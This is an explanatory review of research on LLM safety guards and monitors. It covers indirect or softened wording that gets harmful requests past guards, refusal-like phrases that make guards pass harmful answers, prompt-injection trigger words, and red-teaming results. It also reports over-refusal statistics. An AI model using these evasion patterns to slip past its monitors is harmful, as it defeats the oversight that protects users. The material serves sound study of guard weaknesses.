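The gap between the two groups is another reason a guard may miss what the target model understands. The open-weight models in the study were fairly small, at 7 to 33 billion parameters, and developers often build guard models on open-weight models of about this size or smaller.

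## The case that safety layers follow wording

A guard model processes the whole message, so unlike a word list, it could detect a harmful request in unfamiliar words. Several studies suggest that guards and refusals still depend heavily on wording. Most of these studies measure false alarms on harmless messages that sound dangerous. The best evidence on missed harm comes from one study, published in September 2026.

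### The same request in three wordings

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and used a language model to rewrite each at three levels of explicitness. An indirect version implies its aim, a direct version states it plainly, and a blunt version spells it out without softening. For the removals firm that refuses to move pianos, an indirect request would be "My piano would look so much nicer upstairs", a direct one "Can you carry my piano upstairs?", and a blunt one "Carry my piano upstairs, I know it's against your rules".

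The comparison only works if all three versions ask for the same thing. Two language models checked this for every request, and two people checked a sample of 100 without knowing which version was which. The people judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of cases, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they put all three versions in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time (guessing would give 17%), mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the rest is therefore much more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

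The main target model was Google's Gemma-4-31B, with its reasoning switched off. Karne sampled eight replies to each version and counted the version as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered more of each kind (482, 114 and 27), and it also answered the indirect versions most often and the blunt ones least.

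Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered softer versions of them. To test whether the softer versions were simply milder requests that Gemma was right to answer, Karne graded the answers against the original requests. For 297 of the 344 (86%), two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful, and human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful. So Gemma could interpret and fulfil most of the softer requests, and a guard's failure to flag them would matter.

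### What the guards flagged

A guard usually produces a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which the system flags a message. To compare the guards fairly, Karne set each one's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot messages, and kept that threshold for all three wordings. If a guard flags more of the blunt versions than the indirect ones, the difference must come from the wording.

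| Guard | Indirect versions flagged | Direct versions flagged | Blunt versions flagged | Missed, of the 344 requests that softer wording got answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

All four guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. The effect was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. However, its verdicts on 17 to 25% of the requests changed between runs, so Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

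Ordinary recall includes requests that the target model would have refused anyway, so Karne also calculated recall on only the requests it answered. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the indirect versions that Gemma refused but only 4% of those that Gemma answered. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 63% and 55%, so it added much more protection beyond Gemma's own refusals.

These two groups contain different requests, so the gap could partly reflect topics on which both Gemma and the guards are lenient. Karne split the requests into eight categories of harm and found the gap remained in each when the four guards' results were pooled. The flag rates in the table avoid this problem because each row compares the same 647 requests.

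The guards often scored indirect requests higher than ordinary messages, but many of those scores still fell below the threshold. Given one harmful indirect request and one ordinary message chosen at random, WildGuard scores the request higher 96% of the time, and Llama Guard 3 does so 70% of the time. When Karne allowed the guards to flag 10% of ordinary messages, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Few operators would accept a filter that stopped that many ordinary messages.

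It is also reasonable for a guard that receives only the text to flag blunt requests with more confidence than indirect ones. A blunt request may state outright that the act is illegal or that somebody will get hurt, while an indirect one has more innocent readings. This makes the guards' behaviour more understandable, but it does not help an operator whose chatbot has given a harmful answer.

### More layers, similar misses

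Karne also tested three monitors that examine the target model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a message. At the same 1% threshold, they flagged 43% to 45% of the indirect requests, but only 21% to 24% of those that Gemma answered. Gemma clearly identified what people wanted, which might have given the monitors an advantage over a guard.

Gemma's activations suggest why. Researchers can compare a model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts and measure how far a new prompt lies towards the harmful side. For 284 requests, Gemma refused the direct and blunt versions but answered the indirect one. On average, the indirect versions of these requests lay 2.4 standard deviations closer to the harmless side than the direct versions. Gemma could apparently identify a request's aim and still represent it as less harmful, so a monitor based on that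 representation would make the same mistake.

Operators often combine monitors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. When each monitor could flag 1% of ordinary messages, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. But that pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary messages, and gpt-oss-safeguard missed only 116 when Karne allowed it to flag that many. When Karne limited each pair to 1% in total, flagging every message that either monitor flagged never beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores helped in one of the 21 pairs, which then missed 133. All seven monitors together missed 184.

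Karne attributes this partly to monitors missing the same requests. If two monitors miss *a* and *b* of the 344 requests independently, both should miss about *ab*/344 of the same requests. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed more than this, but never by more than 23 requests. For WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, the formula predicts 149 joint misses, and the pair had 163. Most of the problem seems to come from the stricter thresholds the monitors need to share a false-alarm budget.

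### Steering a guard's verdict

To find out whether bluntness itself affects a guard, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations and left the text alone. The first step was to measure how the activations differed, on average, between the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests. Karne then added some of this difference to the activations for indirect requests from the other half, using only those that Gemma had answered:

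h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activations, d is a vector with the direction of the average shift from indirect to blunt wording and the length of a typical shift, and α is the fraction of d added. At α = 1, an indirect request's activations are moved as far as blunt wording would usually move them. The table shows the share of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged.

| Fraction added (α) | Shift measured on harmful requests | The same shift without its harm component | Shift measured on harmless requests | Random shift |
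|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Karne measured the shift in the fourth column on indirect and blunt versions of 450 harmless messages, so it contained nothing about harmful content. It still made Qwen3Guard flag almost all the requests. It also moved the guard's internal measure of harm about as much as the shift measured on harmful requests did, so the guard seems to represent bluntness and harm in much the same way.

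The third column is harder to interpret. Karne removed the part of the shift that lay along the guard's harm direction, and much of the effect remained. But a model may store information about harm in several directions, so removing one may leave others in place. Karne tested only one guard this way and regards the result as consistent with the flag rates, not as proof of their cause. Further training on reworded versions of the same requests made the guard much less dependent on explicitness, so the behaviour is not fixed.

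### Harmless messages that sound dangerous

Evidence of false alarms goes back further. For *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to kill time at an airport. Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, nearly all of them questions about the private details of fictional characters. The researchers attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words.

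One category of test questions combines an alarming verb with a harmless object, as in "What's the best way to gut a fish?" Llama 2 fully or partly refused 64% of these questions, apparently because it gave too much weight to the verb and too little to the object. Such a model might also answer a harmful question if the verb is novel and the object is the only alarming word, but the test contains no such questions.

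Some newer models have improved. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 340 similar safe prompts. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%, while Qwen2-VL, which also processes images, refused more than a quarter. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 also refused fewer of the unsafe prompts than Qwen2-VL, so their low rate of false refusals may come partly from a general tendency to answer, and not only from a better grasp of meaning.

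*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 real conversations from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, refused 30.5% of the messages that contained security vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Both figures count vague or evasive answers as refusals.

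The researchers describe the two groups of messages as equivalent in meaning, but they did not create them by rewording the same messages. A student who writes "payload" is probably working on a different task from one who doesn't, and refusal rates varied by task, from zero for log analysis to 43.8% for system hardening. The listed words also explain only a small part of the refusals. Given the overall refusal rate of 12.2%, only about 5% of the messages can have contained them, so roughly seven in eight refusals must have been of messages without any.

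Campbell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a statistical test. They tried to predict refusals from the security vocabulary and from students' statements that they had permission, and scored 0.572, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A perfect score is 1. Predictions from embeddings of the whole messages scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to have responded to each message's overall resemblance to harmful requests, to which single words contribute. A novel verb would change that resemblance somewhat, but the nouns and the topic would stay the same.

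One comparison in the study does keep the task constant, and it shows that wording affected how often the models refused. The models refused 21.8% of messages in which students said they had permission, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team. When the researchers removed these statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

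### Trigger words in prompt-attack defences

Some filters look for prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model that processes it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether such filters react to words that are common in attacks, such as "override", in harmless messages. They tested 113 harmless prompts that each contained three of these words, then tested the same prompts with the words removed. The table shows the share of prompts that each filter rejected.

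| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words affect some of these filters considerably, but much less consistently than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure matches the difference between the first two columns for Lakera Guard, but those columns contain different prompts. The last two columns are a better test. There, trigger words account for only about 11 points for Lakera Guard, less than one point for Deepset, 30 points for ProtectAI v2, and most of the rejections by PromptGuard 2.

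The researchers also studied two methods that train the target model itself to resist such attacks. The resulting models rejected at most 16% of the prompts with trigger words, but they had learned another shortcut. After one of these methods, Llama 3 refused 6% of harmless exam questions that came first in a prompt and 90% of those that came second, presumably because injected instructions tend to come late in the training examples.

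These false alarms show that a safety layer can respond to features other than harm, but not how often it misses harm when the usual words are absent. The layer may overreact to "override" and still recognise an attack that does not contain that word.

### Stated identity and dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) also seems to support this case. The researchers asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user stated an identity, such as being Black or Singaporean. In others, the user stated no identity, and the instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B refused far less often when dialect implied the identity than when the user stated it. The researchers conclude that safety training relies too much on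 explicit keywords.

The details make this conclusion doubtful. Of the 1,743 replies counted as refusals, only 38 cited a policy or declined outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to "provide the full prompt", which looks more like confusion than caution. There were 630 evasions when the user claimed to be Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 when it was in standard English with no stated identity. Most of the drop must therefore have come from leaving out the user's introduction, which also mentioned a job in sales. Singaporean English produced only 16 evasions, fewer than standard English, so dialect may have some effect of its own. But the prompts were ordinary encyclopedia sentences, so we can learn little from the study about how dialect affects the detection of harm.

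### Grammar can mislead a model too

Paying more attention to grammar may not fix safety layers that respond too much to words, because models can also use grammar as a shortcut. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* by studying syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in training data. A model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same template.

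To test this, the researchers trained three sizes of OLMo-2 on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, using different templates for each subject area. The largest model got 94% of the facts right when the prompt used a template from the right area and 40% when it used one from another area. Replacing important words in the familiar template with their antonyms changed the prompt's meaning but barely lowered the score (93%). Replacing them with random words of the right part of speech lowered it to 13%, so the model still relied partly on the words.

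The researchers also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. When GPT-4o judged whether messages were positive or negative, using prompts with synonyms, it scored 69% with templates that counted as belonging to the task and 36% with others. But a template counted as belonging to the task if the model had already answered correctly with it, so the method itself created some of this gap. The experiment with OLMo-2 is more convincing because the researchers controlled the training data. In a further test, unfamiliar combinations of template and topic made OLMo-2-7B refuse harmful requests less often in some cases and more often in others.

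A syntactic template records only the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, whereas a sentence frame also carries a meaning such as transfer. "She mooped him something", "She gave him something" and "She knitted him something" have the same template, so a guard that associated it with harm would react to all three. Such a guard might score well on harmful requests with novel verbs without using their meaning. A guard that associated a template with harmless topics might miss a harmful request that had it, even one with a familiar verb.

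### No direct test of novel verbs

None of these studies varies the verb's familiarity while keeping the sentence frame the same. Karne's indirect versions differ from the direct ones in vocabulary, framing and length at once. Campbell and colleagues compared different messages, and the trigger-word study added or removed words that the filters already knew. No study appears to have directly tested novel verbs in fixed frames yet, at least among the preprints where most of this research first comes out.

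Two studies from 2026 each cover part of this question. *Mood Matters* takes 100 harmful requests and 100 similar but harmless ones, and rewrites each in seven ways that differ in mood (such as command or question), tense or voice. This tests how refusals respond to grammar, but only with familiar verbs. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* uses invented verbs in fixed sentence frames, but does not study safety.

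Novel verbs have not been tested directly, so we have to infer their effect from the effect of explicitness. Karne's direct versions name the harmful action in neutral words, without the charged vocabulary of the blunt versions, and the guards still flagged between 74% and 89% of them. The large drop came with the indirect versions, which no longer named the action. A request with a novel verb does not name the action either, but it still openly asks for something to be done and usually names the things involved. Its flag rate is therefore probably between those of the direct and indirect versions, which for Llama Guard 3 could be anywhere from 15% to 77%.

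Even this wide range is based on the assumption that an unfamiliar verb affects a guard as softer wording does. The verb may have less effect, because it changes only one word, or it may make the guard more likely to flag the request. Some guards are also less sensitive to wording. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found that rewording users' requests in English hardly changed the verdicts of general-purpose models acting as guards, although these models judged an AI agent's next action and not the request itself.

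## The case that safety layers read enough of the meaning

A guard can be sensitive to wording and still catch most harmful requests that contain a novel verb. The verb is only one word in the message, and the target model also has to interpret it correctly for the request to work. Some guards also reason about what the user is requesting, and others check the model's answer. There is evidence for each point, but none comes from tests with novel verbs.

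### The words that remain

The request "Could you moop my piano up to the second floor?" still includes the piano, the destination and the direction of travel, and a safety layer can use all three even if it can't interpret *moop*. The harm in a request usually comes from its nouns, context or purpose, and a novel verb doesn't change those.

Some safety systems first check a message's topic, which hardly depends on the verb. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to pick out content about subjects such as biology and self-harm, and a slower model then reviews what they find. A question about a virus is about biology whatever its verb is, so an unfamiliar verb is unlikely to keep the classifiers from flagging it.

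This works less well when the harm depends on the verb. "Dan mooped his sister at the wedding" could mean that he hugged her, teased her or hit her. The nouns and the plain transitive frame fit all three. Computer security has a similar problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose this field for their study of Google's monitors partly because harmful requests there closely resemble common and useful ones about defence. Someone who wants to protect a server and someone who wants to damage it will both mention the server, so a topic classifier will pick out both messages. The next step has to work out what each person wants to do to the server, and that information is usually in the verb.

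The argument is therefore strong for requests that name a distinctive substance or weapon, and weak for requests about people and everyday objects. Nobody seems to have counted how many harmful requests fall into each group. Still, if a guard cannot distinguish Dan hugging his sister from Dan hitting her, the target model may not be able to either.

### Who understands the verb

A harmful request is of little use unless the target model understands it, and a verb too obscure for the guard may also be too obscure for the target. Heavy disguise seems to make models less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one form of disguise and to 32.3% with another. A single novel verb changes a message much less, so it probably impairs the target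 much less.

The table sets out the possible combinations. It is an inference, since no study has measured how often each one occurs with novel verbs.

| | Guard understands the request | Guard does not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **Target understands it** | The guard can flag the request | The target may give a harmful answer that nothing blocks |
| **Target does not understand it** | The guard can flag a request that would probably have failed anyway | The target asks what the verb means, or answers a different question |

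Only the top right cell is a serious problem for the guard. How many requests fall into it depends on how well each model understands novel verbs and on whether they fail on the same ones. If the target understands a share *t* of the requests and the guard a share *g*, the share *e* in that cell must lie within these limits:

max(0, t − g) ≤ e ≤ min(t, 1 − g)

Suppose the target model correctly interprets 80% of harmful requests with novel verbs and the guard model correctly interprets 60%. The share that the target interprets correctly but the guard does not is 20% at best, when the target also interprets every request that the guard does. It is 32% (0.8 × 0.4) if their failures are independent, and 40% at worst. Models trained on similar text probably have difficulty with the same verbs, which would keep the share towards the lower end of this range.

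However, *g* may be well below *t*, because a guard has to check a great many messages and developers usually make it smaller than the target. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the target could double the cost of running the system. Anthropic used a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, its small model at the time, to guard the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many guards also give a verdict without reasoning first, and only reasoning models did well at translating whole passages of nonsense. The risk is therefore greatest when a small guard that doesn't reason checks messages for a large reasoning model.

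One way to narrow the gap is to use an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the target model's activations. The probe has access to whatever information about the verb the target has computed by that point. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes detected requests for cyberattacks about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combined system had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

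But Karne's tests of such probes showed that understanding a request is not the same as recognising it as harmful. The table also leaves out the possibility that a guard flags a message because of its nouns without understanding the verb. The top right cell therefore shows where a comprehension gap would do damage, but the number of harmful answers could be higher or lower.

### Guards that reason about a written policy

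A guard that receives a written policy with each message may depend less on the vocabulary of its training examples. If the removals firm's policy forbids "arranging the transport of a piano, whatever the customer calls it", a guard that has never seen the verb "moop" could still infer that mooping is a way of moving a piano, because the mooped piano ends up on the second floor. It could then conclude that the request breaks the rule.

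OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of its internal tool Safety Reasoner, which was trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when its judgements under a policy matched those of human experts. The results in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) suggest that this kind of training helps. The test gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking, so a guard can apparently be smaller than the model it protects and still apply policies more accurately.

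On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that the smaller version performed better than Llama Guard under the same 14 categories of harm, though not as well as a model the researchers had trained themselves. In Karne's test, gpt-oss-safeguard was the guard least affected by how explicit a request was, although it still missed many indirect requests.

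The closest thing to a test with unfamiliar words puts the invented terms in the policy rather than in the message. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote three policies for each of 1,000 chatbot conversations. The first has separate rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third expresses rules of the same kinds through fictional concepts that the policy defines. Models had to name every rule that the conversation broke, usually five to seven, and no others. The table shows how often they got the whole list right.

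| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

When given the whole policy, the guard almost never got the more complicated lists right. It did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, so most of its difficulty came from combining rules. Invented terms remained hard for both models. The third kind of policy is also longer, which may explain part of the drop. An exact match is also a very strict standard. A guard that only has to decide whether a message breaks any rule can get several details wrong and still block it.

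More reasoning helped most on the policies with invented terms. On a score that gives credit for near misses, GPT-5.5 gained 14.5 points on those policies when it moved from low to very high reasoning effort, compared with 5.5 points on the policies with exceptions and very little on the simplest ones. This supports the idea that reasoning helps a guard cope with unfamiliar language. But Zhang and colleagues also found that reasoning models sometimes match keywords. For example, GPT-5.5 could treat a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had only attributed it to somebody else or denied it.

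Policy-reading guards also may not really follow the policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which should have changed the verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, gave the right verdict in 64% of these cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. Its accuracy also fell from about 82% to 74% when the researchers reordered the rules. DynaGuard seems to rely partly on a general standard of what is unsafe, which could depend on wording even if the policy doesn't.

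*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to reasoning guards. Na trained the same small Llama model on the same data with and without written reasoning. The two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 on F1, which combines the share of harmful items that are flagged with the share of flagged items that are harmful. When a reasoning guard wrote out its reasoning several times, the majority verdict differed from the original for only about 5% of messages. The guard's activations early in the reasoning also indicated its final verdict, so the written steps may mostly have justified a decision it had already reached.

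Reasoning can make a guard harder to use. When Na allowed only 1% false positives, a reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful items, while a classifier about a third of its size caught 44.8%. The reasoning guard tended to rate items as either almost certainly harmful or almost certainly safe, which left little room to set a useful threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning improves overall accuracy but can reduce recall at strict settings.

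These results don't rule out that reasoning helps with novel verbs. Na tested reasoning guards with at most three billion parameters on standard collections of messages, and suggests that those collections may be too easy for reasoning to help much. A guard has little to work out when the message already contains familiar words for the harm. Na expects reasoning to help more when a decision takes several steps. Inferring an unknown verb's meaning from its frame and nouns before applying a rule would be such a decision. However, the experiments with invented languages suggested that a single novel verb may be too easy for reasoning to make much difference.

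Speed and cost are more practical limits. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run on everything, and safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing power in some of its recent launches. Researchers are trying to reduce the computing power such guards need by replacing most of the written reasoning with a few internal steps. Li and colleagues built one such guard that ran about 11 times faster than a comparable model with written reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) adds a separate component that can write an explanation when an auditor wants one.

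For now, messages often have to be flagged by a classifier that uses little compute before they reach the reasoning guard. If the classifier misses a novel verb, the better guard never receives the message. But the first classifier can be very sensitive, because passing a message on for review doesn't block it. An early two-stage system at Anthropic sent about 10% of traffic to its second stage. At a similar setting in Karne's test, WildGuard caught most of the requests it had previously missed, while Llama Guard 3 still missed most of the requests it had missed before. How much a sensitive first stage helps therefore depends heavily on the classifier.

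### Filters that check the answer

Even when a request is oddly worded, the answer usually has to be in ordinary language to be useful. If a customer asks to have a piano mooped upstairs and the chatbot replies with a price for carrying the piano, even a keyword filter could block the reply, because it contains both *carrying* and *piano*. A trained classifier would also find the reply easier to classify than the request, because the target model has replaced the novel verb with a familiar one.

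This doesn't always work, because the target may adopt the customer's word and explain how to "moop the piano round the landing". An answer-side classifier that receives only the reply would have the same difficulty as one that receives only the request. Earlier Anthropic systems had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and people found ways to produce answers that looked harmless on their own. The company's researchers replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then repeatedly checks the answer in the context of the request as the target writes it. The exchange classifier therefore also receives any explanation of mooping that the customer has given.

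Anthropic paid testers to look for methods that would defeat these systems on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious failure means that one method got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Computing cost relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% |
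| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier had about half the failure rate of the separate classifiers, but with only two failures the difference could easily be due to chance. The later systems also had lower rates, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. However, the systems guarded different target models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the testers' rewards along the way.

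The last system shows how these designs fit together. A probe monitors the target's activations throughout the exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores, which are logits (numbers that rise with the estimated probability of harm):

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one alarming token would not flag an exchange. This should also make the probe less dependent on any single verb. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of queries.

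Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other than those of two classifiers, and that combining the probe and the classifier helped considerably. Karne found almost no benefit from combining monitors, but that study tested general-purpose guards on many kinds of harm, whereas Anthropic trained its monitors for one narrow area. That area also suits a guard unusually well, because useful answers about such weapons have to name particular materials and equipment. The same design may not work as well for harassment or fraud, where a harmful answer may contain only everyday words.

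Guards that check a model's answers can also respond to wording rather than meaning. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues found that guards often passed harmful answers that also contained refusal-like phrases. Without the phrases, WildGuard caught 67.4% of the harmful answers in one test set. Adding them made it pass more than half of these, or 37.7% of the set. Neutral phrases had this effect on only 0.7%. The guards received the request as well as the answer, so context alone did not prevent these errors.

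The likely cause is a shortcut in the training data. One of the datasets used to train WildGuard has 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". A guard trained on these examples can learn that an answer is safe if it sounds like a refusal. This could matter for novel verbs if a target model only partly recognises the harm, expresses reluctance and then helps anyway, though nobody has tested how often that happens.

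Not all guards share this weakness, and it can be reduced. In the three families of guards where Feng and colleagues could compare sizes, the smaller model was generally more affected. Switching off a small share of each guard's internal components reduced the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on how well they otherwise detected harm. Reasoning did not reliably protect guards, since the phrases also misled both versions of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The two most resistant guards, one with reasoning and one without, were trained on data based on Aegis2, a collection whose creators had added 5,200 safe answers that explained a danger, suggested an alternative or otherwise did more than refuse.

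## What the training data teach

A guard that passes a harmful answer because it sounds like a refusal has learned from training data in which refusals are nearly always labeled "safe". This pattern appears in WildGuard's data and in the data behind GuardReasoner, which Feng and colleagues also examined and where only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled "harmful". A guard can learn to use the words in users' requests as shortcuts in the same way.

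### Scoring words against labels

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for such words in WildGuard's training data. They scored each word by its local mutual information with a label:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

Here w is the word and y is the label, "safe" or "harmful". The fraction compares how common the label is among texts containing the word with how common it is overall, so the logarithm is positive if the word makes the label more likely. The factor p(w, y), the probability that the word and the label occur together, gives common words more weight than rare ones.

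Suppose the removals firm that refuses to move pianos trains its own guard on 100 messages, 50 that it should accept and 50 that it should refuse. The word *how* appears in 20 of the acceptable messages and 5 of the others. Then p(how, accept) is 20/100, or 0.2, and p(accept | how) is 20/25, or 0.8, while p(accept) is 0.5. With natural logarithms, the score is:

LMI(how, accept) = 0.2 × log(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.094

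Now suppose *tuner* appears in two acceptable messages and in none of the others. It predicts the label perfectly, but its score is only 0.02 × log(1 / 0.5), or about 0.014. A guard trained to get as many training examples right as possible gains more from *how*, although the word has nothing to do with pianos. It will then tend to accept "How soon can you get my piano upstairs?"

*Moop* does not appear in the data, so it counts neither for nor against a message. A guard that relied only on scores like these would judge "Could you moop my piano upstairs?" entirely by the other words and the question mark. But most current guards start out as language models that have already learned something about sentence frames, so they may be able to infer what *moop* means. The scores describe the data and indicate only which shortcuts are available to a guard.

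### What WildGuard picked up

In WildGuard's training data, the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can" were most strongly associated with the "safe" label. To test whether guards rely on such cues, Tasawong and colleagues strung together random selections from the 100 words most strongly associated with the "harmful" label. The resulting messages were meaningless, so a guard should have let them through. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of these messages as the number of words increased, which did not happen with words chosen at random from the model's vocabulary. Safe cues had the opposite effect on both guards, especially NemoGuard.

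Words alone can produce an "unsafe" verdict, but real messages also have grammar and meaning. Tasawong and colleagues measured how common the cues were in six public test sets, two of which are especially informative. The flag rates in the last column are calculated from each set's size and the precision and recall the paper reports for WildGuard.

| Prompts | Share of words that are safe cues | Share of words that are harm cues | Flagged by WildGuard |
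|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless | 29.4% | 13.2% | 1% |
| XSTest, harmful | 36.2% | 13.5% | 92% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless | 3.7% | 31.2% | 45% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 2.5% | 34.3% | 99% |

WildGuard flags nearly half of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, which have much the same mix of cues as its harmful training examples. It flags almost none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are full of safe cues. The cues therefore probably cause many false alarms, although the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways.

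The table gives much less reason to think that safe cues cause misses. XSTest's harmful prompts contain even more safe cues than its harmless ones, but WildGuard still catches 92% of the harmful prompts. It must be responding to something other than these two lists of 100 words. That could be the meaning of the prompts or rarer words that are alarming in themselves, and a novel verb would remove one of those words.

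Tasawong and colleagues then tried to correct WildGuard's verdicts without retraining it. The guard scores each message twice, once as written and once with the words in random order, and part of the second score is subtracted from the first:

corrected score = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

Shuffling keeps the words but destroys the sentence frame, so the guard's second score is based on the words alone. The weight λ depends on the share of cues in the message, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, correcting for harm cues raised average precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe cues raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%.

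This trade-off is unsurprising because the name of a weapon is both a shortcut and evidence of harm. Subtracting the effect of the words removes some of the shortcut and some of the evidence. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that developers need to address shortcuts during training, using more varied data and methods that favour meaning.

### Questions and commands

Four of the five strongest safe cues are typical of questions. Tasawong and colleagues show "Write", "Generate" and "Create", which typically begin commands, among the words associated with harm. They explain that WildGuard's developers generated much of its training data with language models, and that such data tend to follow fixed patterns. The safe examples are often questions, and the harmful ones are often commands. The apparent word-based shortcut is therefore partly based on grammar.

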